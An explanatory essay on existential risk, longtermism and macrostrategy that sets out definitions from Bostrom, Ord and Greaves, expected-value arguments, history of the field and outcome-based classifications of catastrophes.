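# Existential Risk and the Ethics of the Far Future: Classifications, Arguments and Their Use in Macrostrategy

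## What existential risk, longtermism and macrostrategy are

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Scientists and writers have worried for two centuries about particular ways humanity might end, but existential risk became a single field of study only in the early 2000s.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the further claim that the most important feature of our most important decisions today is their effect on the far future. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions could shape humanity's long-term future.

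A person can care about one of these without the others. If someone thinks extinction is likely this century, the eight billion people who would die are reason enough to try to prevent it, whatever she thinks about the far future. A longtermist may decide that the best way to help later generations is to improve the values or political institutions they will inherit.

### Catastrophes with and without recovery

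The Black Death is an example of a catastrophe that humanity survived. Between 1346 and 1353 the plague killed between a quarter and two-thirds of all Europeans, according to the estimates collected by Fabiano (2023) in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?* The global toll is less certain because hardly any records survive from Asia. Fabiano puts it at roughly 10% of the world's population: about 5.5% from the death of a third of Europeans, 1.5% from a similar death rate across the Middle East and North Africa, and 3% from an assumed death rate in China alone of half Europe's. An earlier literature review gave a range of 5% to 15%. The population recovered and, over the following centuries, grew far beyond its old size.

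A large asteroid impact could be an existential catastrophe. An asteroid about ten kilometres across struck the Earth 66 million years ago, and the impact is the leading explanation for the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that an impact of that size today would threaten human extinction, although some researchers expect a few human populations to survive. The impact would be an existential catastrophe if nobody survived, because everything that people might later have done would be lost as well. It would be an appalling catastrophe but not an existential one if a few thousand people survived and their descendants eventually restored civilisation.

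A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Researchers have not agreed on how great the harm must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic meets only the first threshold. It killed about 17.5 million people, or 0.9% of humanity, by Fabiano's preferred estimate, and about 5% by the highest estimate in the literature. The Black Death killed almost exactly a tenth of the world's population.

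Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether humanity could ever recover from it, not on how many people die. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classed even a world war with conventional weapons as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that such a war would be extremely horrible. A catastrophe can also be existential even if billions of people survive. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) includes a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out.

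### Expected value, axiology and future people

Most arguments about existential risk rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can pay for a clinic that will certainly save 100 lives, or for a flood barrier that has a 1 in 100 chance of saving 20,000 lives and will otherwise save nobody. The expected value of the barrier is 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 lives, twice that of the clinic, even though the barrier will probably never save anyone.

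An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, and it leaves open what anyone ought to do. A woman might well make the world better by giving away nearly all her income, but many philosophers would deny that she has a duty to do so. Similarly, someone can agree that extinction would be the worst outcome and still ask how much the living must give up to prevent it.

Axiologies disagree about how to value people who do not exist yet. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total, so adding a good life adds value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, and creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. In their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's summary of the person-affecting view: "in favor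 of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

### How the idea developed

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but in most of them some people survive, on Earth or in an afterlife. The idea that humanity might die out permanently from natural causes is much newer. Beard and Torres point out that most naturalists doubted whether any species could go extinct until Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that certain bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Lord Byron soon imagined a lifeless Earth in his poem "Darkness" (1816), and Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) follows the sole survivor of a worldwide plague. Darwin later persuaded scientists that humans belong to the same natural order as other animals. Still, until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual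 heat death of the universe.

Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some of its builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom calls this the first man-made existential risk. Physicists now know that the bomb could not have ignited it, but he argues that a risk depends on what people have reason to believe at the time. Former Manhattan Project scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later its editors introduced the Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight. They moved it to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons.

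Bertrand Russell took the warning to the public in "Man's Peril", a BBC broadcast of 23 December 1954 that McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* lists among his best-known essays. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* followed in July 1955, signed by Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others. The signatories already distinguished between catastrophes the world could recover from and those it could not. They wrote that if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries, whereas a war with hydrogen bombs might well end the human race. They argued only that human extinction could not be ruled out, because nobody knew how far the radioactive dust would spread.

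In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked sunlight. In the early 1980s, Carl Sagan and his colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities might have a similar effect after a nuclear war, called nuclear winter. How severe such a winter would be is still disputed, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly.

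Philosophers asked how bad extinction would be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared the death of everyone with the death of nearly everyone, and concluded that the first would be worse by a far larger margin than most people suppose. On the podcast Hear This Idea, the Cambridge researcher S. J. Beard discusses how Parfit's work motivated the modern existential risk movement (*S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*).

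John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) combined a survey of threats with an attempt to estimate humanity's chances from almost no evidence. His "doomsday argument" runs roughly as follows. About 100 billion people have lived so far, at the upper end of Beard and Torres's range. If there will only ever be 200 billion, a person picked at random from all of history has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion. If there will be 100 trillion, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Our early position is therefore 500 times more likely if history is short, and anyone who began with even odds between the two should end up at 500 to 1 in favour of the short one. The result depends on the starting odds, and a person who began 1,000 to 1 confident in the long history would still favour it by 2 to 1. The argument also requires each of us to reason as if we had been picked at random from everyone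 who has lived or will live. Beard and Torres note that people outside the field are generally sceptical of such reasoning.

Beard and Torres date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier authors had mostly studied one threat at a time, or had considered only extinction and collapse. Bostrom grouped all such threats into one class, sorted them by outcome, and treated lost potential as what they had in common. His idea of that potential came from transhumanism, the hope that people will use technology to move beyond their biological limits, and, on Beard and Torres's reading, from something close to the total view. They think these commitments narrowed the field's early appeal, since most people share neither.

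The next wave of interest came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many began with global poverty. Some then reasoned that if most people who will ever live have yet to be born, the largest opportunities to help might lie in the future. Accounts differ on who named the resulting view, longtermism. Beard and Torres credit Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, while The Conversation's *Longtermism* credits the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill with coining the word in 2017. The second account looks right, and the mix-up probably arose because Beckstead had defended much the same position earlier.

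Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of the movement, introduced these ideas to general readers in *The Precipice*. His central claim is that the risks to humanity's future are real but that people can still choose to avert them. He thinks humanity is in danger because its power to destroy itself has grown much faster than its wisdom. He opens with the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to launch it on any of the three sister vessels. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused.

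The academic case for longtermism grew more ambitious at about the same time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) pointed out that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and called neglecting that future a serious mistake. The word "longtermism" reached the headlines in 2022. MacAskill published a popular book that August, endorsed by Elon Musk, and in November a company founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main financial backers, collapsed.

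### Macrostrategy

Bostrom pioneered macrostrategy as a field of research, according to the reference entry *Macrostrategy* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In a 2016 talk, also called *Macrostrategy*, he discussed the difficulties of trying to maximise the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions. One difficulty is that we can predict only so far ahead. Another is what he calls a crucial consideration, roughly an idea or fact that would overturn one's priorities if taken into account.

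The careers organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its guide *Macrostrategy research* that the field has no single agreed name and overlaps with what people used to call global priorities research. Typical projects include looking for large problems that nobody has noticed, ranking the known ones, and asking what it would mean for civilisation to go well. Much of the current work concerns artificial intelligence, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is becoming difficult to do serious macrostrategy without it.

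Someone who compares distant outcomes needs to know which catastrophes are permanent and how bad a permanent loss is. A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that a plague has a 10% chance of striking this century and would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people, after which humanity would recover fully. Another hazard has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. In deaths alone the plague is ten times worse:

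- Plague: 0.1 × 800 million = 80 million expected deaths.
- Extinction hazard: 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths.

On the total view, the people who would otherwise have lived later also count. If each good life that never begins is a loss equal to one death, and there would have been *F* such people, the expected loss from the extinction hazard is 0.001 × (8 billion + *F*). This exceeds the plague's 80 million once *F* passes 72 billion. On a person-affecting view, *F* drops out of the sum and the plague remains the greater concern. The ranking depends on the axiology, since the facts about the two hazards are the same in both cases.

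The classification matters just as much, because the first calculation depends on humanity recovering from the plague. Suppose the plague, if it struck, had a 1 in 100 chance of eventually leading to extinction. It would then carry the same 0.1% risk of extinction as the other hazard, but with far more expected deaths among people now alive, so it would be worse on either view. This is presumably why the Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* covers both the assessment of existential risks and population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different people.

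Whether any of this should change what people do depends on a series of further questions:

1. What exactly counts as an existential catastrophe, and what is the "potential" that it destroys?
2. In what different ways could humanity lose that potential?
3. What could cause such a loss, and by what steps?
4. Does the size of the future make preventing it more important than almost anything else?
5. Do people who may never exist count, and what do the living owe them?
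6. If the risk is high, is preventing extinction worth more or less?
7. Can anyone sensibly act on effects so hard to predict, or on probabilities so small?
8. Is it better to aim at survival, or at improving the future that survivors will have?
9. Should governments base policy on the far future?
10. How have these ideas shaped the research that people actually do?
11. Which of the arguments hold up, and what remains unsettled?

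## What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom has defined existential risk in two slightly different ways. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, opens with his 2002 definition, which covers dangers that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers dangers that threaten either the "premature extinction" of such life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

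The words "premature" and "desirable" are new. Humanity will die out at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Bostrom adds "premature" because he does not count that as a catastrophe if humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential. "Desirable" makes it explicit that only some kinds of development are worth having.

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats this definition as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left, and his discussion makes clear that he means a permanent loss.

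### Humanity, but not only *Homo sapiens*

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He sees no reason to think that the boundary of a biological species matches anything we have reason to value. Our descendants might evolve, or alter themselves with technology, until they could no longer interbreed with people like us. This would end *Homo sapiens* without necessarily being bad. Bostrom thinks such a change might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing it might itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord also has more than one species in mind, and *Are existential risks just about humanity* cites his phrase "humanity (or our descendants)".

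Others in the field have defined existential risk as a threat to our species. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the think tank IEET, cites an example of that definition from the website of a Cambridge research centre, and discusses what "intelligent life" covers. If a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees, Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe. He thinks it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve while the Earth remains habitable, and its members might lack the qualities we value. His answer is sensible but fits awkwardly with his definition, because an intelligent species descended from chimpanzees would also be intelligent life that originated on Earth.

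Greaves adds sentience to the requirement. She thinks human extinction would matter more than that of other species partly because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being. Replacing us with machines that feel nothing would normally be a catastrophe, though perhaps not if the machines created many other beings with good lives. The end of life on Earth would not count if people were flourishing on other planets. A thriving alien civilisation would not make the loss of humanity less catastrophic, because she is concerned with how much value is lost, not with its share of the universe's value.

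### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, which counts only extinction, can place the catastrophe too late. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) illustrate this with a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction-only definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, but most of the damage was done when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

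Greaves lists other cases that a definition limited to extinction would miss. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely.

*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that the gap between these cases and extinction is smaller than it looks, because a civilisation that never recovers is stuck on Earth and so dies out much sooner than one that spreads through space. On this view, most of the value lost comes from early extinction. This is right only if humanity would otherwise have settled space, and a definition should not depend on that.

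*Endgame Philosophy* makes the opposite complaint, that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so relegated historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. The category is narrow, but a catastrophe outside it can still be among the worst things that have ever happened. The complaint is therefore a stronger objection to people who ignore everything outside the category than to the definition.

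Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, because everyone understands it.

### How much must humanity lose?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change their story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether the takeover is still an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to deny that it is one, since we have the same reasons to avoid it as before. But if we say that it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, a blog post about their report, has "most" in place of "a large fraction".

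An example with invented numbers shows how the definitions differ. Suppose humanity's future has a 50% chance of being worth 100 and a 50% chance of being worth 0, the same as if humanity went extinct immediately. A plague leaves survivors but cuts the chance of the good future to 10%. Expected value falls from 0.5 × 100 = 50 to 0.1 × 100 = 10, a loss of 80%, but the best attainable future is still worth 100.

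| What the definition measures | Before the plague | After the plague | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether humanity is extinct | No | No | No |
| Value of the best attainable future | 100 | 100 | No |
| Expected value, if losing over 50% counts | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Expected value, if losing over 90% counts | 50 | 10 | No |
| Value of the future that actually happens | Unknown | Unknown | 40% chance that it is |

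Greaves considers thresholds of 50% and 90% both reasonable, and the plague falls between them. She does not think this is a defect, because the concept itself is vague.

### What "potential" could mean

Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's settles the plague case until we know what "potential" means. In a note, Ord considers defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still open to it. Greaves rejects this because of cases like a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so the definition implies no loss of potential, even though the takeover is exactly the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. She adds that, strictly speaking, hardly any future ever becomes impossible. A quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble an extinct humanity, so under this definition even extinction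 would leave our potential intact.

The same reading also counts too many events as existential catastrophes. Suppose humanity has, in addition to its 50% chance of a future worth 100, a one-in-a-million chance of a future worth 1,000, and some event removes that tiny chance. The best attainable future drops by 90%, from 1,000 to 100, but expected value drops only from 50.001 to 50. It would be odd to put this loss in the same class as extinction, because humanity would almost certainly never have used the potential it lost.

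Ord also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. In the plague example, the survivors' potential would then be very high if perfect conduct would give them a 95% chance of the good future, even though in practice their chance is 10%. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people fear are catastrophic precisely because we do not expect humanity to act well in them. She concludes that expected value is the only satisfactory interpretation of potential, and that it is less confusing to just say "expected value".

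I would be a mistake to think that this settles every case, however.

 

Humanity might keep its potential but never use it, a possibility that *Are existential risks just about humanity* also raises. Bostrom's 2013 paper is inconsistent about whether this counts as an existential catastrophe. His official definition requires that potential be destroyed, but he soon restates it as the "permanent and drastic failure" of intelligent life to realise its potential. A civilisation that could always have done far better but never did meets the second definition, even though nothing destroyed its prospects. Under an expected-value definition, its history might contain no catastrophe, because its prospects might have been poor from the start or have declined gradually.

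### Judging before or after the fact

Expected value depends on how likely the various futures are, not on which one happens. Greaves also considers an after-the-fact definition, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's actual value.

The last row of the table applies this to the plague, assuming that the plague never turns a bad future into a good one. In 50% of cases, the future would have been worth 0 anyway, so the plague destroys none of its value. In 10%, the good future happens despite the plague. In the remaining 40%, the plague turns a future worth 100 into one worth 0, and it is an existential catastrophe only in these cases. People living just after the plague could not know which case they were in. People could still have called the plague an existential risk beforehand, since risk is about what might happen.

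Greaves thinks this definition is reasonable but notices an odd consequence. Suppose she helps someone across the road, and this slightly alters who meets whom and which children they have. A century later, someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship. On the after-the-fact definition, helping someone across the road was an existential catastrophe. She does not consider this a reason to reject the definition, because nobody could have foreseen the outcome and refusing to help might just as easily have led to disaster.

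We might try to avoid the result by limiting which harms count. If we count only harm that is part of the event itself, as the drownings are part of a tsunami, extinction would hardly qualify, because most of the loss comes in the centuries that follow. We might instead count only losses that follow from the event in a reasonably predictable way. Greaves points out that this is already close to a before-the-fact definition, and that it may be more natural to use expected value.

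### Which probabilities?

Anyone who uses expected value must say which probabilities they mean. Bostrom's view of the first atomic test suggests that he means the probabilities an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the available evidence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use objective probabilities, which do not depend on what anyone knows.

Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a person has. She warns against identifying a catastrophe by how these probabilities change over time, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to revise an estimate. We should instead take the current probabilities and ask what they would become if the event happened.

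The two ways of doing this treat bad news differently. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used powerful AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Suppose they think they have a 50% chance of overthrowing it and reaching a future worth 100, then find proof that the regime is permanent.

- **Conditioning** means asking what they should believe on learning that the proof exists. Expected value falls from 50 to about 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.
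- **Counterfactual imaging** means asking what would happen if the proof turned up, holding fixed everything that came before. Finding a document does not make a regime permanent, so expected value stays at 50 and the discovery does not count.

Greaves prefers imaging because the discovery only reveals a catastrophe that has already happened. Decision theorists use the same distinction to separate acts that cause good outcomes from acts that are only signs of them. Greaves admits that conditioning would do little practical harm, since it would not give anyone a good reason to avoid finding out the truth.

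This case is simpler with objective probabilities. The chance of overthrowing the regime was already close to zero, whatever people believed, and the discovery does not lower it. But it is hard to say what objective probabilities are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 at the level of particles, and no event changes the odds. Greaves therefore considers the chances in larger-scale descriptions of the world, such as John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". Psychology, biology and social science might give different chances for the same event, though, and it is unclear which should count.

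Evidential probabilities also have a problem with past catastrophes. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, their evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the probabilities. The natural reply is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover. Greaves finds the choice between the two approaches somewhat unclear, and prefers evidential probabilities mainly because they avoid having to choose a level of description.

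### Greaves's preferred definition

Greaves adds the condition that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants. After 2200, life returns to normal. With enough victims, expected value would fall as much as in an extinction. Greaves suggests that we may want to exclude this case, because the dangers people worry about would make things worse across the whole of the future.

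On her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She uses evidential probabilities and counterfactual imaging, and measures the loss against immediate, painless extinction. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where E(V) is the expected value of the future, X is immediate extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. For the plague, the left side is 50 − 10 = 40. With α at 0.5 the right side is 25 and the plague qualifies, while with α at 0.9 it is 45 and the plague does not.

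### Lucky recoveries and existential hope

Suppose the survivors of the plague are lucky and reach the good future. The plague was then never an existential catastrophe on the after-the-fact definition, but it was one on an expected-value definition, with the recovery as a second event that raised expected value from 10 to 100. Greaves thinks the expected-value description captures both why the disaster was worth almost any effort to avoid and why it turned out much less badly than anyone expected. Her permanence condition need not change the verdict if we read it as being about how the whole future looked when the plague struck.

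Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a very large gain in expected value an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event an existential hope. Their clearest example of a eucatastrophe is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. Greaves suggests that the industrial revolution may have been another, and that the settlement of space could be one in the future.

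An uncomfortable consequence of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is that two events can both be existential catastrophes even though one is about a hundred times worse than the other. Suppose a dictatorship reduces expected value from 50 to 0.5, and the last hope of escape later disappears, reducing it to 0. They count both events as existential catastrophes because each destroys most of the expected value that was left, but the first destroys 49.5 and the second only 0.5.

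Cotton-Barratt and Ord associate existential hope with making the world robustly prepared for whatever comes, rather than averting particular threats. Greaves finds the connection unclear, since general preparations against danger are also a way to reduce existential risk. Reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope often coincide. If a future worth 100 has a 50% chance, securing it would double expected value and losing it would reduce expected value to zero, so anything that improves the odds serves both aims. The two aims differ when the good future is already 99% likely. Securing it would then add only 1 to an expected value of 99, too little to count as a eucatastrophe, but losing it would still be an existential catastrophe.

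### Why the definition needs a value judgement

We need some view of what is desirable to tell whether humanity has lost its potential for desirable development, but not to tell whether it is extinct. Bostrom imagines a rich and powerful civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience. Whether this future is a catastrophe depends on whether wealth and capability have any value when there is nobody to enjoy them. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy, where some cases are clear (a black hole is not a democracy) but others cannot be classified without taking a stand on values.

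People can also be wrong about what is valuable. Bostrom describes a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, it would still carry an existential risk, because the future they chose might be badly flawed in a way they hadn't seen.

Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, for instance because scientists often avoid explicit value judgements. Greaves is not persuaded, and observes that the only purely descriptive definitions so far count only extinction.

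Bostrom's concept is partly evaluative, but he denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. He counts every premature extinction of humanity as one, even though some theories of value imply that certain extinctions would be relatively benign. One existential catastrophe might also prevent a worse one. Suppose a collapse of civilisation leaves humanity permanently impoverished but prevents an otherwise certain extinction. For Bostrom, the collapse is an existential catastrophe that we should be glad of. On an expected-value definition, it is not a catastrophe if the survivors' lives are worth living, because it improves humanity's prospects.

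Greaves's definition has the opposite weakness. It uses extinction as the standard of badness, and she acknowledges it picks out very bad events only if extinction would be very bad. Suppose someone expects so much suffering in the future that they value it at −100, compared with 0 for extinction. With α at 0.9, the right side of her inequality becomes −90. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, which is greater than −90, so it would qualify as an existential catastrophe, leaving aside the permanence condition. Greaves says anyone who holds such a view would need a different benchmark, and leaves open what it should be.

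## Classifying existential risks by outcome

Humanity would lose its potential if it went extinct or got stuck under a bad government, but these outcomes have little else in common. Bostrom proposed classifications of existential risks in 2002 and 2013, and Ord proposed a simpler one in 2020. All three sort risks mainly by outcome, so a nuclear war and an asteroid impact belong together if both kill everyone.

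### Scope and severity

In 2002, Bostrom began with a grid that classifies risks of every kind by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly the group would suffer). A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it kills them or irreversibly ruins their chance of living the sort of life they want, as a lifetime in prison would.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
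|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Global" in this grid covers both everyone alive and their successors. If a plague killed nine people in ten and the survivors rebuilt within a thousand years, it would be terminal for most people alive but endurable for humanity. "Endurable" is an awkward label for an event that kills seven billion people.

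Bostrom solved this in 2013 by adding two wider scopes. A trans-generational risk affects humanity for many generations, and a pan-generational risk affects all or almost all future generations. He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", meaning death or a permanent, drastic drop in quality of life. The plague can now be crushing without being existential, because an existential risk must be both crushing and pan-generational.

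The 2013 grid also has a third level of severity, "imperceptible", which brings it to fifteen cells. If every future generation had to do without one obscure poem, the loss would be pan-generational but not existential, because hardly anyone would notice it.

Bostrom mentions in a note that both scales could be extended. A risk of "cosmic" scope would also stop other intelligent life from arising in the part of the universe that events on Earth can affect. "Hellish" severity would cover conditions much worse than death. He explores neither, but the second is close to the subject of a separate literature on astronomical suffering.

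### Does the grid belittle genocide?

In Bostrom's 2002 grid, genocide ranks one step below existential risk. *Endgame Philosophy* calls his approach callous and argues that genocide threatens the whole species, because those who commit it want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. The chapter draws on Hannah Arendt, who described concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. It also cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the collapse of ecosystems, economies and cultures that others now fear climate change will bring.

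The best reply comes from Bostrom's own paper. He puts genocide in the terminal column, at the same intensity as extinction, so the two differ only in how many people they affect. He also warns that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. He calls a Nazi-style Reich endurable for humanity only on the assumption that it lasts a decade. If such a regime took over the world and permanently remade humanity, as the critics fear, he could count that as an existential catastrophe.

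The critics are right, however, that the grid is a ranking. Bostrom says that, for a given probability, risks become more serious towards the existential corner. But he ranks them only by the size of the loss, assuming for simplicity that the value of lives adds up. The grid leaves out the wrong that one group does to another. Bostrom hints at this when he remarks that killing everyone would at least be impartial, whereas genocide is often racist or nationalist.

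His remark that history's worst disasters are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" is harder to defend. He adds that they have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness, which is difficult to believe of the two world wars, but the classification does not depend on either claim.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 classes take their names partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". Three of the four definitions refer to "posthumanity", a society that humans might one day become, whose members would have much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives.

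- A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster. Someone might release self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that eat the biosphere.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse and be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach.
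- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives, but in a form that is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. An "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer, might improve itself so fast that it takes over the world and runs it to suit itself.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value.

Bostrom's main example of a whimper is evolutionary. Software minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition among them could be very fast. Some would spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything we value that does not help them compete. If the hobbyists and their rivals start out equal in number, and the hobbyists grow by 1% a year while their rivals grow by 2%, the rivals outnumber the hobbyists by about 19,000 to 1 after a thousand years.

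If property rights were almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists might keep what they had and become a tiny minority. Bostrom thinks this would be a whimper only if enough potential were lost. Without secure property rights, he fears the hobbyists would die out. A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. He concludes that the only way to avoid these outcomes may be a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government.

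### Technological maturity instead of posthumanity

Bostrom's 2013 scheme classifies existential risks by whether humanity reaches technological maturity. He defines this as the ability to produce almost as much, and control nature almost as fully, as any civilisation feasibly could.

Human extinction, the first class, means dying out before that point. An engineered virus that killed everyone this century would be an example.

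Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. It has three subclasses:

- Unrecovered collapse: humanity loses much of its present technology and wealth and never regains it. Bostrom expects that even a complete collapse would normally end in rebuilding, so this scenario needs a special reason why it does not. One possibility is a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and that nobody can erase.
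- Plateauing: progress levels off far below maturity, for example because a stable world regime blocks new technology.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers over and over. Each new civilisation might rediscover nuclear weapons and destroy itself with them.

Recurrent collapse needs an unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere, too weak to kill everyone, and reliable enough to strike each time despite chance and any lessons people have learned. Bostrom argues that the pattern becomes less likely to hold the longer it has to last. If each cycle had a 10% chance of breaking the pattern, it would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of lasting twenty cycles. The pattern could end when civilisation reaches maturity or when it collapses and never recovers.

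Flawed realization means that humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably" flawed. The flaw is dismal if only a small part of the possible value can still be achieved, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly fix it. In unconsummated realization, humanity never puts its technology to good use. It might, for example, fill the future with minds far less happy than they could have been. In ephemeral realization, things go well at first but are bound to decay. For example, humanity might split into factions that can never reunite and that use up the resources of space in a race to claim them.

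In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens. This differs from ephemeral realization because the decline was not already bound to happen. Bostrom thinks the only thing we can do about this class now is reach maturity in good shape. The risk still affects how much reaching maturity is worth. For example, a 20% chance of later ruin that left nothing of value would lower the expected value of arriving safely by 20%. He suspects the chance is low, since a mature civilisation would have many space colonies, few dangerous technologies left to discover and superintelligent advice.

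The new standard separates what a civilisation can do from what it chooses to do. Suppose our descendants settle thousands of planets and live well, but permanently forbid anyone to enhance human minds or bodies. On the 2002 scheme this looks like a crunch, because they will never become posthuman. On the 2013 scheme they can still be technologically mature, because maturity requires only the ability to develop and deploy the relevant technologies quickly. Whether they have wasted their opportunities is a separate question. People who don't share Bostrom's transhumanist hopes can also value technological maturity more easily than posthumanity, since greater capability and more resources would help with almost any aim.

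*Endgame Philosophy* still takes the later scheme to count anything that keeps humanity from a transhuman condition as an existential failure. This is an overstatement, because a mature civilisation does not have to enhance anyone. But Bostrom includes the ability to modify human biology among a mature civilisation's capabilities, so a society that could never acquire it might not qualify as mature.

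One flaw in the 2013 scheme is that extinction and stagnation overlap. A stagnant humanity will eventually die out without reaching maturity, so it meets both definitions. The sensible reading is to classify a future by whatever first ended the chance of reaching maturity. If civilisation collapses for good in 2100 and the last people die half a million years later, this counts as stagnation rather than extinction.

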